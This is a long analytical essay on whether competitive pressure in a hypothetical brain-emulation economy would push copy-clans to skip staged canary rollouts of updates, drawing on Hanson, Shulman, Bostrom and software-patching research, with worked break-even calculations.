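# Competitive pressure to skip staged exposure in fast emulation economies

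## What staged exposure is and why competition might end it

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but a small literature, much of it by economists and philosophers, asks what would happen if somebody did. Because emulations are software, they could be copied, and an employer who could copy a good worker for the price of a computer would have little reason to hire anyone else. These writers foresee an emulation economy, in which emulations do most of the work.

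Staged exposure is a precaution that an emulation economy might take when changing a large number of copies, for instance by teaching them something new. A few copies get the change first and are observed, and the rest get it only if those few do well. Software companies often update their servers this way. Intense competition might end the practice. A firm that changed all its workers at once would benefit sooner than a firm that waited, and if being first were profitable enough, careful firms would have to stop waiting or shrink.

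### Copies, clans and subjective time

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compared making an emulation to porting a program to a new machine. A programmer who knows the programming language can port software without understanding how it works. Similarly, a scan would record the state and connections of each small unit of a brain, and a computer would run a model of each unit. Nobody would need to know how the whole brain produces thought. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines an emulation as matching a system's outputs by running the same internal dynamics, whereas a simulation need only match the outputs. People who have ported a mind without understanding it have to test a change to see what it does, because they cannot work out the effects on paper.

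Two copies are identical at the moment of copying and diverge as their experiences differ. In his book-length forecast *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) calls all the copies descended from one scanned person a clan. A clan could contain perhaps billions of near-twins, according to a passage from Hanson reproduced in Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*.

Emulations need not run at human speed. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said that running a mind twice as fast takes twice the hardware. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) takes subjective time, meaning time as the running mind experiences it, to be proportional to the speed of computation. At 1,000 times human speed, a mind experiences a year in about 8.8 hours, a month in 44 minutes and an eight-hour working day in 29 seconds. The economy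 would also grow faster, doubling in size every few weeks in Hanson's forecast.

Suppose a clan consists of a million accountants, all copies of one woman, running at 1,000 times human speed. Its managers, who are probably also copies of her, have a new training package that covers a revision of the tax code and a quicker way to reconcile ledgers. They expect it to make each accountant a few per cent more productive. They can give it to all million accountants now, or give it to 10,000 and wait.

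### What counts as an update

An update is any change meant for many copies. The accountants' package is about as mild as updates get, but even so, the clan can deliver it in two very different ways. It can have every accountant take the course, which at a subjective month each takes a million months of work. Or it can train one accountant and replace the others with copies of her, which takes one month but loses whatever the replaced copies had learned about their own clients. Replacing copies with a newer saved state is a drastic update because it carries over everything about the trained copy, including moods and mistakes that nobody meant to spread.

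Hanson expects short-lived copies, which last only one working day, to do most of the work. A clan run this way starts new copies from a saved state every subjective day, or about every minute and a half of clock time. Once managers replace the saved state, every copy has the update by the next subjective day. Updates therefore reach the whole clan at once by default, and staging them takes extra effort because someone has to keep most of the clan on the old state.

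Other updates alter the mind's settings. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines software changes that mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expects most such experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill and a few to make it more productive. New supporting software also counts as an update, such as the accountants' virtual office or the program that runs the brain model. It may not change the mind itself, but Holden Karnofsky observes in Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* that whoever controls a digital person's virtual environment could have almost unlimited control over that person. A fault in the environment can therefore do as much damage as a fault in the mind.

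Clans could try all of this out beforehand, and emulations make trials easy to run. Shulman describes subjecting thousands or millions of copies to different teaching methods, building the next generation from the best performers and deleting the rest. In staged exposure, unlike a trial, the first copies to get the update do the clan's real work for real clients. Software firms want both because, as *Canarying Releases*, a chapter by Google engineers, explains, test environments never quite match the live system, and tests probably miss some of what happens in it. An emulation clan could narrow that gap. Hanson thinks emulations would agree to spend time in simulated situations that they could not tell from reality, which is a better test than most of today's engineers can run. It is hard to say how much staging would add after tests that good, and a manager in a hurry will be inclined to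 conclude that it would add nothing.

### Why copies fail together

Suppose the accountants' package contains an error, a rule about leased equipment that is wrong in one unusual case. If a million strangers took the course, some would have met the case before, some would distrust the rule, and colleagues checking the work would catch many of the mistakes. But copies of one woman share her blind spots. If she doesn't notice the error, the copy who reviews her work probably won't either, and the clan will file many returns with the same mistake. This is a correlated failure, in which one fault harms many copies at once because they are alike.

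Nobody can measure the effect in emulations, but copies of language models give a rough idea of it. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of one small model bet against each other on questions that paired a true answer with a false one. The copies' errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.70. If N forecasters make errors with pairwise correlation ρ, the number of independent forecasters they are worth is

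N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

which comes to about 1.4 for the ten copies. More copies hardly help, because as N grows the formula approaches 1/ρ, and that is about 1.4 as well. With forty copies the researchers measured 1.48. The market of ten picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% that a single copy managed alone. By the same formula, a million accountants with that correlation would supply 1.4 accountants' worth of second opinions.

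The same figure will not apply to the accountants, because they will have drifted apart over subjective years with different clients, whereas the language-model copies had no separate lives. The questions also came from a set built around popular misconceptions, which may have raised the correlation. A fresh update counteracts drift, though, since it gives every accountant the same new material on the same day. Using reviewers from another clan might help somewhat. When Begin and colleagues compared different model families, the correlation fell to 0.40, which is still far from independence.

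Two broader surveys of AI agents also treat similarity between agents as a risk. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how one unusual input can cause every agent built on the same model to make the same mistake, and how their agreement makes the wrong answer look reliable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists shared security holes as a risk. Among the accountants, a shared hole would let a fraudster use the same trick on every one of them.

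The copies that receive an update first are the canary group, named after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. The canary window is how long the clan watches these copies before the update goes further. Google's engineers give the example of a release that fails 20% of the requests it handles. If all traffic goes to the release, the overall failure rate is 20%, but if only 5% does, the rate is 1%. Likewise, if a million accountants each prepare one tax return, a package that spoils one return in five spoils 200,000 when every accountant has it and 2,000 when only 10,000 do.

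The copies' similarity causes the danger, but it also makes the canary group a good guide, because ten thousand copies of the same woman will react much as the other 990,000 would. If each copy handles five returns a day, a mistake that arises once in 50,000 returns will come up about once a day in the group, so rare faults need not take long to find. Faults that develop slowly take longer to find, however large the group is. If the shortcut makes her careless after a subjective year of using it, the canary group can't reveal that until the year is up, which for this clan takes 8.8 hours by the clock.

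Watching is useless if the fault spreads in the meantime. A firebreak is a deliberate separation that stops a fault in some copies from reaching the others. The canary accountants would keep their own client files, not teach the shortcut to colleagues, and contribute nothing to the saved state from which the clan makes new copies. The clan would also keep the old state so it could go back to it. This is inconvenient because, during the window, the clan runs two versions of itself that have to deal with each other.

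### The claim and its four premises

A clan with time on its hands would probably put up with the nuisance. The argument that a clan in intense competition would not rests on four premises:

1. Waiting costs output.
2. Rivals turn a lead into lasting gains.
3. The clan bears only part of the harm when an update fails.
4. Nobody can compel the clan to wait.

If all the premises hold, voluntary staging erodes, though not necessarily all at once. Managers shorten the window, shrink the canary group, and exempt updates that look harmless, and a clan that refuses loses business to clans that do these things. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which competitors accept risks they would prefer to avoid. It adds that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome, which here would mean that one or more of the premises fails.

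If the update is an improvement, waiting reduces output almost by definition, since 990,000 accountants work the old way during the window. A window of one subjective month lasts 44 minutes, and whether that is long depends on how fast everything else moves. Google's engineers note that a team releasing 20 times a day needs much shorter canary windows than a team releasing weekly. Determining whether the lost output matters requires a calculation that includes the gain from the update, the chance of failure and the economy's growth rate.

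A few per cent of output for 44 minutes matters little unless the lead lasts. It might last if clients left for good, or if the early profits bought hardware for more copies. The main evidence that it would last comes from forecasts by Hanson and Shulman, who both expect small advantages to be enough to displace rivals in an emulation economy. Race models, which are mathematical models of rivals choosing between speed and care, are also relevant. Their results depend heavily on how large a prize the modeller gives the winner.

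The argument is troubling because of its premise that others bear part of the harm. When the wrong returns come to light, clients pay penalties and their lenders find that they relied on false books. The clan covers some of this through damages and lost custom. If it covered all of it, a clan that skipped the canary group would be risking only its own money, and a risk worth taking for the clan would be worth taking overall, except where the clan gained merely by taking business from rivals. Hanson's forecast weakens the premise somewhat, because he expects clans to serve as units of finance and liability. Bostrom and Shulman likewise suggest that related copies may share responsibility. But a clan cannot pay out more than it owns, and a fault in a million copies at once might well cost more than that. Experiments and field studies offer some evidence on how much care people and firms take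 when they face competition and others carry part of the loss. Failures of ordinary software offer evidence on how far a bad update spreads and who pays for it.

Much of the case that competition would force clans to skip staged exposure rests on assumption. Hanson told io9 that he assumes low regulation because such scenarios are easier to analyse, although he also argued that cautious jurisdictions would lose out to quick ones. A better test is how well norms and rules have worked in other competitive fields. It also matters how anyone could check what a clan does to its own copies, because a rule against skipping does little if nobody can detect violations.

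### How little there is to go on

Little has been written directly on whether competition would end staged exposure. Shulman comes closest to claiming that it would, in a passage on alterations that raise productivity at some risk of insanity or changed values: "competitive pressures could force widespread adoption of the risky changes". The passage is about which changes clans adopt and leaves open how they introduce them. A clan could adopt even a very risky change a few copies at a time. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) look for policies that would make the technology safer, and their conclusions concern the order of research, computer security and openness. Zanichelli and colleagues leave ethical and social questions out of their survey of the field.

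There is no emulation economy to observe either. Zanichelli and colleagues report simulations that reproduce the basic behaviours of a roundworm with some 300 neurons, and models spanning the whole brain of a fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapse is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Mapping all of it is still far from feasible, technically and economically, according to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?*, an account of a 2026 review. The experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) did not expect whole brain emulations soon, but thought AI could speed up their arrival.

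That leaves forecasts, models, and analogies with existing firms and machines. The forecasts matter most at first because they supply most of the picture of an economy in which small leads last and regulators stay away.

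## What forecasts of emulation economies say about competition

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* assumes that brain emulations are cheap to make. Hanson then applies standard results from physics, economics and the other social sciences to build a detailed picture of a world with emulations. Where he needs a number, he picks the most likely value or a simple one that makes the next step easier. He usually assumes competitive markets and light regulation, so the book explains a good deal about how competition would work under light regulation but cannot show that regulation would be light.

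Another of his outdated assumptions is that emulations would arrive while other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human abilities, leaving employers with no other substitute for human workers. In a blog post, *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he estimated that at past rates of progress AI would need two to four centuries to match people in a typical subfield. AI has advanced far faster than that. Emulations that arrived now would compete with AI as well as with each other, and the cheaper of the two would set the wage. If anything, this competition would add to the pressure he describes.

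### Why copying pushes wages down

Suppose a skilled emulation earns $100 a day and the computer she runs on rents for $10. Whoever has the right to copy her can run a second copy on another rented computer and keep $90 a day from its work. A third copy earns nearly as much, and the owners of other skilled emulations do the same. Each copy adds to the supply of skilled work, which lowers the wage, and to the demand for computers, which raises the rent. In Shulman's account, copying continues until the falling wage meets the rising price of computing.

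Training adds a little. In the io9 interview, which is also on Gizmodo, Hanson gave a rule that in symbols reads

w = h + T / N

where w is the wage in a job, h is the cost of renting and running the hardware, T is the cost of training one emulation for the job, and N is the number of copies made after the training. If a million accountants are copies of one woman who took a month-long course, each of them has to earn back less than three seconds of it. The rule favours large clans, because a clan with only a hundred copies would have to recover several hours of training from each.

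Human wages in rich countries have escaped this process because children take many years to raise and people choose to have few of them. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) points out that average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. A copied emulation is an adult worker immediately, so a population of emulations could double in days or less, and no economy could grow faster than that for long.

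Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once emulations of 1,000 different people compete for jobs and about 1,000 useful tweaks to the mind are available. The number of people presumably matters because, if only two or three minds had been scanned, their owners could agree to limit copies and keep wages up.

A factor of four lets an emulation survive some loss of income. One who earns three times her rent can work the old way during a 44-minute canary window, or for a week, and still pay the rent. In the perfectly competitive market that Shulman considers, wages only just cover the hardware, so an emulation who falls slightly behind cannot afford to run. Emulations are poor in both forecasts, but the penalty for waiting is much larger in Shulman's.

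### Why a thousand clans do most of the work

Second-best accountants have jobs today because the best one can serve only so many clients. Emulations can be copied, which removes that limit. Suppose two emulated accountants can each rent the same kind of computer for $10 a day, and one produces work worth $12 a day and the other $10.50. At first both can cover the rent. But every extra copy of the better accountant earns a profit, so her copies keep renting computers until the rent passes $10.50. The second accountant can then no longer cover her costs, and her copies disappear from the trade.

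Hanson concludes from this that most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans, whose members would be about as elite as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. These clans would know each other well and discriminate against less common ones, making it harder for newcomers to break in. No single clan would take every job, because jobs differ and a specialist would beat a good all-rounder in most of them. The reasoning would work much the same with 300 clans or 5,000.

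If the clans were equal in size, a failed update that reached all of one clan would disable a thousandth of the workforce. But clans specialise, so the same failure might disable half the accountants in a city.

### Why the economy would double in weeks

Factories today can often add machines faster than they can find people to run them, so each extra machine adds less output. An emulation economy avoids this limit because its factories also make the computers that its workers run on. Labour and machinery therefore grow together, and doubling both doubles output. Growth is then limited mainly by how long factories take to reproduce themselves and everything they depend on.

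Hanson estimates the economy's doubling time in two ways, both quoted by his colleague Bryan Caplan in a hostile review on Econlib (2016). The first starts from a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. If it could make the other half as quickly, it could copy itself in a week, and if the other half took ten times as long, in five weeks. The second starts from past increases in growth. The economy grew faster under farming than under foraging, and faster again under industry, and another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time to between a week and a month. Hanson uses a month in the rest of the book.

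Forecasts of growth in an emulation economy are uncertain. On round figures, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years under foraging and every 1,000 years under farming, and it now doubles about every 15 years. Another acceleration as large as one of the previous two, by a factor of 250 or 67, would give a doubling time of three to twelve weeks, so the answer depends a good deal on how one measures the earlier eras. The older formal model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* gives much slower growth. In it, machines first complement human workers, which raises wages, and later replace them, after which wages can fall as fast as computer prices. With deliberately conservative settings, growth rises from 4.3% a year to roughly 40%, which doubles the economy about every two years.

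### How a small lead could displace a rival

Shulman writes that a clan free to copy and delete emulations could save an emulation's state at regular intervals, find the moment when she worked best, and start a fresh copy from that moment for every short task. He thinks this could multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. Once every clan does this, it brings no further gains. Gains from experiments on training and on the emulation software accumulate, however, because each generation of copies starts from the best of the last.

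Two features could make such a lead last. Some improvements would exploit quirks of one mind, so a rival clan could not use them even if it stole them. And a clan whose members share its aims could limit its own copying. If an improved accountant multiplied freely, wages would fall and her clan would see little of the benefit. The clan could instead sell fewer copies at a higher price and earn enough to pay for further experiments. An ordinary clan that fell behind would then lose hardware to the leader in the same way as the accountant who produced $10.50 a day. Shulman expects competition in this setting to force clans into alterations that risk insanity or changed values.

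The argument explains well why clans would search hard for improvements, but it gives them less reason to rush an improvement out to every member. By Shulman's account, most alterations would damage the mind, so a clan that gave untested ones to all its members would soon ruin itself. The clans that survive will be ones that try changes on a few copies first. But they will select the alterations that score highest at the end of the trial, including any that do harm only later. Competition of this kind would probably preserve the canary group but shorten the period of observation.

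Clans like those Shulman describes also have their own reason to be careful with updates. They can act as a unit because their copies share motives that the clan has tested, and because each copy agrees to be deleted before her motives have time to drift. An update that shifted those motives would destroy the clan's main advantage.

Bostrom argues more generally that competition removes traits that use resources without bringing in income. He imagines emulations who rent outside modules for arithmetic, language and even decisions about their own lives. Some would rather do their own thinking, like people who grow their own vegetables, but they would be less competitive than those who rent. He points out that the less efficient may die out, or they may keep their numbers while their share of a growing economy shrinks. A clan that insisted on long canary windows might suffer only a shrinking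 share, which its managers could decide to accept.

Unlike growing vegetables, staged exposure has an economic return, because it prevents expensive failures. Bostrom argues that a cautious power would lose out to less cautious ones, but he exempts measures that raise the power's total productivity. By that reasoning, competition would eliminate only the staging that didn't pay for itself, including any that a clan did for the sake of outsiders.

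His modules also add a danger that a clan's own canary group could miss. If fifty clans rent an arithmetic module from one supplier, a bad update reaches all fifty at once unless the supplier stages the rollout.

### Rivalry between jurisdictions

A government could order every clan in its territory to stage updates, but Shulman doubts that any costly national rule would last. Economies might double in perhaps weeks, so a nation that allowed more productive forms of emulation could soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Other nations might drop their rules to avoid this, or the leading nation might impose its own ways on them, by force if necessary.

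Small differences in growth rates add up quickly at such speeds. If two nations start with equal economies, and one doubles every four weeks while the more cautious one doubles every five, the first economy will be twice the size of the second after 20 weeks and six times the size after a year. But a compulsory wait need not slow growth in this way. If the cautious nation does everything its rival does, but one day later, and both economies double monthly, its economy stays about 2.3% smaller than its rival's. The gap would widen if work on each improvement could start only after the wait for the previous one had ended. A clan with copies to spare could usually avoid that by developing the next version while it watches the current one. Shulman's point is therefore a stronger argument against bans than against delays.

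Bostrom thinks only a "singleton" could hold back this sort of competition. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which might be a world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that includes its own enforcement. He adds that even before they had lost anything, powers might give up practices that put them at a disadvantage, because they foresaw the losses. A clan might likewise abandon staged exposure before its rivals did, because it expected them to abandon it.

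Eckersley and Sandberg discuss two conditions that affect how intense the competition would be. The first is the speed of computers when emulation arrives. They think slower processors would make its impact more gradual, which would presumably give clans and governments more time to agree on rules while copies were still few and expensive. The second is whether owners can enforce property rights over computing time. If they can, Eckersley and Sandberg judge emulation comparatively safe, and a clan that wants more hardware has to pay for it. If computing time is easy to steal, a clan could suddenly lose its hardware to an attacker, however productive its members were. Clans would then be least willing to delay security updates.

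### Hanson's reply to Shulman

Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations who will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, and he expects such groups to dominate an unregulated market. Hanson disagrees in another blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observes that organisms and small teams often share values closely but species and nations do so much less, which suggests that shared values become harder to maintain as groups grow. He also doesn't think emulations would need shared values, because property rights, contracts and trade already let people with different aims work together. An emulation could agree to the terms of her life, including when it ends, before anyone created her.

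Another of Hanson's objections directly concerns updates. Shulman's clans keep their members alike by restarting them from a single saved state, which Hanson thinks would greatly reduce innovation. Copies who spend years on different tasks adapt in different ways, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The copy who is best on average may be much worse at each task than the copy who specialises in it.

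If Hanson is right, a large clan would consist of many versions, each trained for its own range of work. He expects all the workers in one range to be copies of the same intensely trained emulation. A clan could then replace all its tax accountants at once with copies from a newer saved state, without changing its auditors. Specialisation would therefore limit how far some faults spread, without anyone having to plan it, but it would not protect against a fault in something all the versions use, such as the program that runs the brain model.

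In his reply, Hanson mostly accepts Shulman's account of competition. He agrees that efficient users of resources displace inefficient ones, and he compares emulations to farmers who starved if they couldn't get enough food from their land. In *The Age of Em* he writes that the emulation world would eliminate unproductive firms and practices more quickly than ours does. He differs on how grim the result would be. In *Caplan Debate Status* he quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who fears that technology will bring new chances to "throw values under the bus for increased competitiveness", and says he is surprised that Caplan takes a similarly dark view.

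### Doubts about Hanson's economy

Caplan calls monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim". He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, such as zoning, natural resources, suitable locations and physical tasks that emulations do badly, which people would have to do at human speed. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's present growth rate. In an exchange that Caplan reproduced on Econlib (2016), Hanson answered that one could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a city or nation would have every reason to clear the obstacles if doing so let it dominate the world. Caplan replied that faster growth runs into more obstacles, and sooner. He put the chance of monthly doubling, given emulations, at no more than one in a million, and predicted that at least 95% of economists who study growth empirically would agree with him.

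Caplan's one-in-a-million estimate is hard to defend when growth has already accelerated twice by large factors. In a shorter Econlib post, he went further and wrote that the economy would never double even annually. In the comments, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked which part of the infrastructure no amount of technology could double in a year. Still, Caplan is right that two loose estimates are weak support for a forecast of monthly doubling.

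Work on automated factories also points to slower growth, at least at first. *The Industrial Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, then runs factories staffed by robots, and finally uses machines built at a very small scale. Only in the last stage does it forecast doubling in days or weeks. It tentatively estimates that, with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to do the thinking, the number of robots would double in around a year. Energy also limits growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to build and yields 10 a day, so it needs ten days to replace the energy used to build it. If all the output went into making more panels, their number could double in about 0.7 of that time. For an economy that ran on such panels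 to double monthly, each panel would need to replace the energy used to build it in about six weeks.

Many economists doubt explosive growth for a more general reason. Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that weak links, the tasks hardest to improve, limit output however much other tasks improve. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* calls their work a good account of how much past growth came from automation, but adds that little in the model is specific to AI. An emulation can in principle do any mental task a person can, which removes many weak links but not the slow physical ones.

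If the economy doubled once a year, a 44-minute wait would cost about a twelfth as much as it would with monthly doubling. But slower growth would not raise wages. A shortage of chips or power would make hardware scarcer, and clans would bid harder for it. So even if Caplan is right about growth, margins could still be thin.

His other main objection is that employers would copy the most docile people they could find and treat them as slaves, since most humans would not regard emulations as human. Hanson replies that slavery has been uncommon in history, that threats of pain motivate skilled workers poorly, and that wages near the cost of hardware would leave little profit in owning emulations. The dispute matters for staged exposure because an enslaved accountant could not refuse an update that might drive her mad, and her owner would count the harm only so far as it reduced her output.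 A self-governing clan would have more reason to wait, since the people deciding would be copies of the people at risk.

### What a quick update would earn

A firm today that held back an improvement for a month might well lose customers. Hanson's forecast suggests that a clan of emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would suffer less from a 44-minute delay, even though its members would experience the delay as a month. He argues that running minds faster does little for economic growth. One mind at that speed needs about as much hardware as 1,000 minds at human speed, so the same computers do the same amount of thinking either way, and factories don't speed up when minds do.

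If the economy doubles every month, an emulation running at about a thousand times human speed lives about 83 subjective years per doubling. In her subjective time, the economy takes more than five times as long to double as ours does. Hanson expects a career of a century or more to fit within a single doubling, so that what she learned at the start stays useful to the end. Updates to her training would then be rare, and a subjective month of watching before each one would be a small part of the time between them.

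Innovation also contributes less to growth in Hanson's forecast than it does today, because much of the growth comes from making more emulations. *Researcher Returns Diminish* considers the case in which innovation accounts for half of growth. In that case, a clan that received every innovation a day late would be about 1.2% less productive than a rival that never waited. That day is 2.7 subjective years, long enough for many slow faults to appear. The rival could not easily speed up innovation by putting more copies on research. Hanson cites measurements in which progress grows only as the square root of the number of researchers, so four times the researchers would find improvements twice as fast. He still says that innovation would matter greatly, and that emulations might find better institutions to promote it.

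Whether a clan could afford 1.2% depends on which forecast is more accurate. The cost is minor if wages are two or three times the rent, but if wages barely cover the rent, it is enough to make the clan lose its hardware. A clan that expected to catch up the next day might borrow to cover the shortfall, and if it still lost the hardware, it could restart from saved copies.

Hanson and Shulman also differ on how much remains to be discovered. Hanson thinks brains will remain too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them beyond a limited set of tweaks, and he assumes about 1,000 of these will be available by the time wages fall. Most later updates would then consist of training and supporting software, and would bring modest gains. Shulman expects experiments to keep raising productivity with each generation. The stronger the case for Shulman's view, the more a clan could expect to gain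 from being first.

Hanson expects emulations to want high variance among trainees, since a clan can copy the best and forget the rest, but low variance among workers, because clients depend on them. This favours caution, since a clan that gave an untried update to every worker would risk disrupting the group it most wanted to keep steady.

The 1.2% is an average, and a clan that discovered an unusually productive tweak would lose more by waiting. If a tweak raised output by 20%, a day's delay would lose the clan a fifth of a day's work, and a rival might find the same tweak during that day. Tweaks with such large gains are also likely to change the mind most, and so to need the most watching.

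## When updating all copies at once pays: a worked calculation

A clan loses a little output each time it delays an update, whereas a fault in an untested update usually does no harm but occasionally causes a large loss. The calculation below compares the two using invented numbers, a few of which can be checked against experience with ordinary software.

### The break-even condition

Suppose an update raises a clan's output by a fraction g. With probability p it has a hidden, serious fault, and if every copy has the fault, the clan loses L days' worth of output. A canary group, small enough that its own losses don't matter, tries the update for T days. If there is a fault, the trial reveals it with probability d. While it waits, the rest of the clan forgoes g·T days' worth of output. It may also lose clients to rivals who didn't wait, and with them another C days' worth of output.

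A clan that updates everyone at once has an expected loss of p·L from faults. A clan that stages still suffers the faults its canary group misses, so its expected loss is p·(1 − d)·L, plus the cost of waiting. Staging therefore pays if

p · d · L > g · T + C

Suppose an update raises output by 5% (g) and has a 1% chance of containing a fault (p), and that a ten-day staged rollout (T) would catch the fault 80% of the time (d). If rivals take nothing during the wait, staging loses half a day's output, so it is worthwhile if the loss from a fault reaching every copy (L) exceeds 62.5 days' output. If rivals take two days' worth of output, L has to exceed 312.5 days.

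But a clan can't lose more than it has. If its whole future is worth 100 days of output, it will never stage in the second case, however bad the fault. That value is plausible even for a business that could last for subjective centuries, because in an economy that doubles monthly, capital earns about 2.3% a day. At that interest rate, a steady income forever is worth only 43 days of it, though an income that grew with the economy would be worth more. With a ten-day window, a clan worth 100 days would stop staging once rivals took more than 0.3 days' worth of output.

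The probability of a fault matters just as much. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, found that vendors had revised or withdrawn 20 of 112 security patches, or about 18%. If p were that high, the 62.5 days would fall to 3.5. Some of those patches probably had only small defects, so 18% is too high for serious faults. For alterations to the mind, though, p might well exceed a half, since Shulman expects most of them to do damage. Staging would then be worthwhile if a fault lost more than about a day and a quarter. Competition is more likely to end staging for routine updates, like the accountants' training package, than for drastic ones.

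### How long to watch

The chance of catching a fault, d, depends on how long the clan watches. With p at 1% and L at 100 days, another day of watching is worthwhile only if it raises d by at least five percentage points. Only the early days can raise d that much, and they often will.

Beattie and colleagues worked out a similar rule for system administrators. The longer an administrator waits to install a patch, the more likely somebody else is to have found any defect in it, but the more likely an attacker is to have used the hole. The best time to install is when the expected cost of a bad patch has fallen to the expected cost of a break-in. In their sample, the median defect took 17.5 days to discover, and one took 500. They suggested installing patches after 10 or 30 days, because discoveries slowed at those points. A ten-day wait would have caught fewer than half of the bad patches.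 If d were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the clan's threshold would rise from 62.5 days to 100, which is all it has.

Malicious code can be found sooner. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) describes William Woodruff's review of ten attacks in which someone slipped harmful code into software that many projects share. A seven-day wait would have stopped the eight attacks whose window of opportunity was shorter than a week, which makes d about 0.8. These waits depend on someone else installing the software first or inspecting it. Beattie and colleagues admit in a footnote that their advice would be much less effective if everybody took it. A clan with a canary group doesn't have this problem, because it tries the update on its own copies.

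A clan can also expand an update in stages instead of going straight from a few copies to all of them. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) presents an algorithm for technology firms that release features this way. The firm sets a budget for harm and a small acceptable probability of exceeding it. At each stage, the algorithm uses the results so far to give the feature to as many users as it can, up to half, while keeping the risk within that probability. A firm that accepts a 5% chance of exceeding its budget across five equal stages can allow about 1% at each.

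Suppose the clan updates 1% of its copies for one day, 10% for the next two days and half for the remaining seven. It then loses 0.31 days of output by waiting, instead of 0.5. But a fault that appears on the ninth day will already have reached half the clan. *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise concludes that no single policy is likely to suit every organisation, and it includes a case in which staging would only risk more downtime.

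### Why speed makes some waits cheap and others expensive

Ten days is a very long time for an emulation. At 1,000 times human speed it is 27 subjective years. A window of one subjective year, long enough to catch the shortcut that makes accountants careless, takes 0.365 days and lowers the threshold from 62.5 days to about 2.3. With g, p and d as before, staging pays if a fault would cost more than the amount in the last column:

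| Canary window | Output lost to rivals | Threshold for L |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | none | 62.5 days |
| 10 days | 2 days' worth | 312.5 days |
| 3 days | none | 18.75 days |
| 0.365 days (a subjective year) | none | 2.3 days |
| 0.365 days (a subjective year) | 2 days' worth | 252 days |

The last row is included because shortening the window doesn't help if rivals still take as much business. If clients leave at a steady rate, C shrinks in proportion to the window, from two days' worth in ten days to 0.07 days' worth in a subjective year, and the threshold is about 11 days. If instead the first clan to offer a service gets a lasting contract, a delay of a few hours may lose as much as a delay of ten days. Race models are needed to study how rivals would respond to each other's choices.

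A clan could shorten the window further by running its canaries faster than everyone else. It could replace 10,000 canaries with 1,000 running ten times as fast on the same hardware. They would process as many tax returns per hour as before, but each would live a subjective year in 53 minutes. This works only for faults that show up in the canaries themselves or in work they do alone.

Waiting is expensive when a fault shows only at the speed of humans or physical processes. If a human tax inspector takes three days to query a return, the accountants wait more than eight subjective years. Human customers are just as slow. Physical tests vary in speed. Hanson calculates that an emulation at 1,000 times human speed would find a body about a millimetre tall natural to control, and tests with such small bodies could presumably be quick. But a test of a full-sized bridge or a chemical process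 will take as long as it does today. As emulations replace humans among a clan's customers and inspectors, more faults will show quickly.

Cloud computing has both kinds of fault. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that monitors updates to Microsoft's Azure data centres. Most catastrophic problems there appear within an hour of an update, so one part of the system examines the hour before and the hour after. Another part examines a 30-day period, because some problems appear only when a customer does something particular, such as opening a certain directory. The paper gives an example that emerged more than 32 hours after the update. Faster servers wouldn't have revealed it much sooner if it depended on what a customer did.

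The monitoring also suggests that d can be higher than 0.8 for severe faults. Over eight months it caught 155 critical failures early in updates to the machines that host customers' work, and no bad update to those machines caused a major outage. About one in 13 of its alarms was false. For a clan, a false alarm means running another canary window on a good update, which loses little time if the window is short.

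Results that arrive late are also harder to interpret. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, point out that a change can affect when something happens as well as whether it happens. An advertising campaign may bring purchases forward but produce fewer or smaller ones. If the new training makes clients sign up sooner but leave more often, the accountants' canary group will look excellent for a while. The paper's error ranges remain valid however often someone looks at the data, but they cover only what has happened so far. Lindon and Kallus advise against declaring a winner early when conditions are changing.

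In an emulation economy, conditions would change a lot during a long window. An economy that doubles monthly grows by 26% in ten days, so the accountants' work may have changed by the time the rest of the clan gets the update. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) describes a related difficulty with machine-learning models whose data shift over time. Engineers retrain a model because conditions have changed, but the same change may have corrupted the new version, and conditions are still shifting while they compare it with the old one.

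### What saved copies can undo

If an update goes wrong, a clan can go back to a saved state. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to archive a copy at least every five subjective minutes, which at 1,000 times human speed is every 0.3 seconds.

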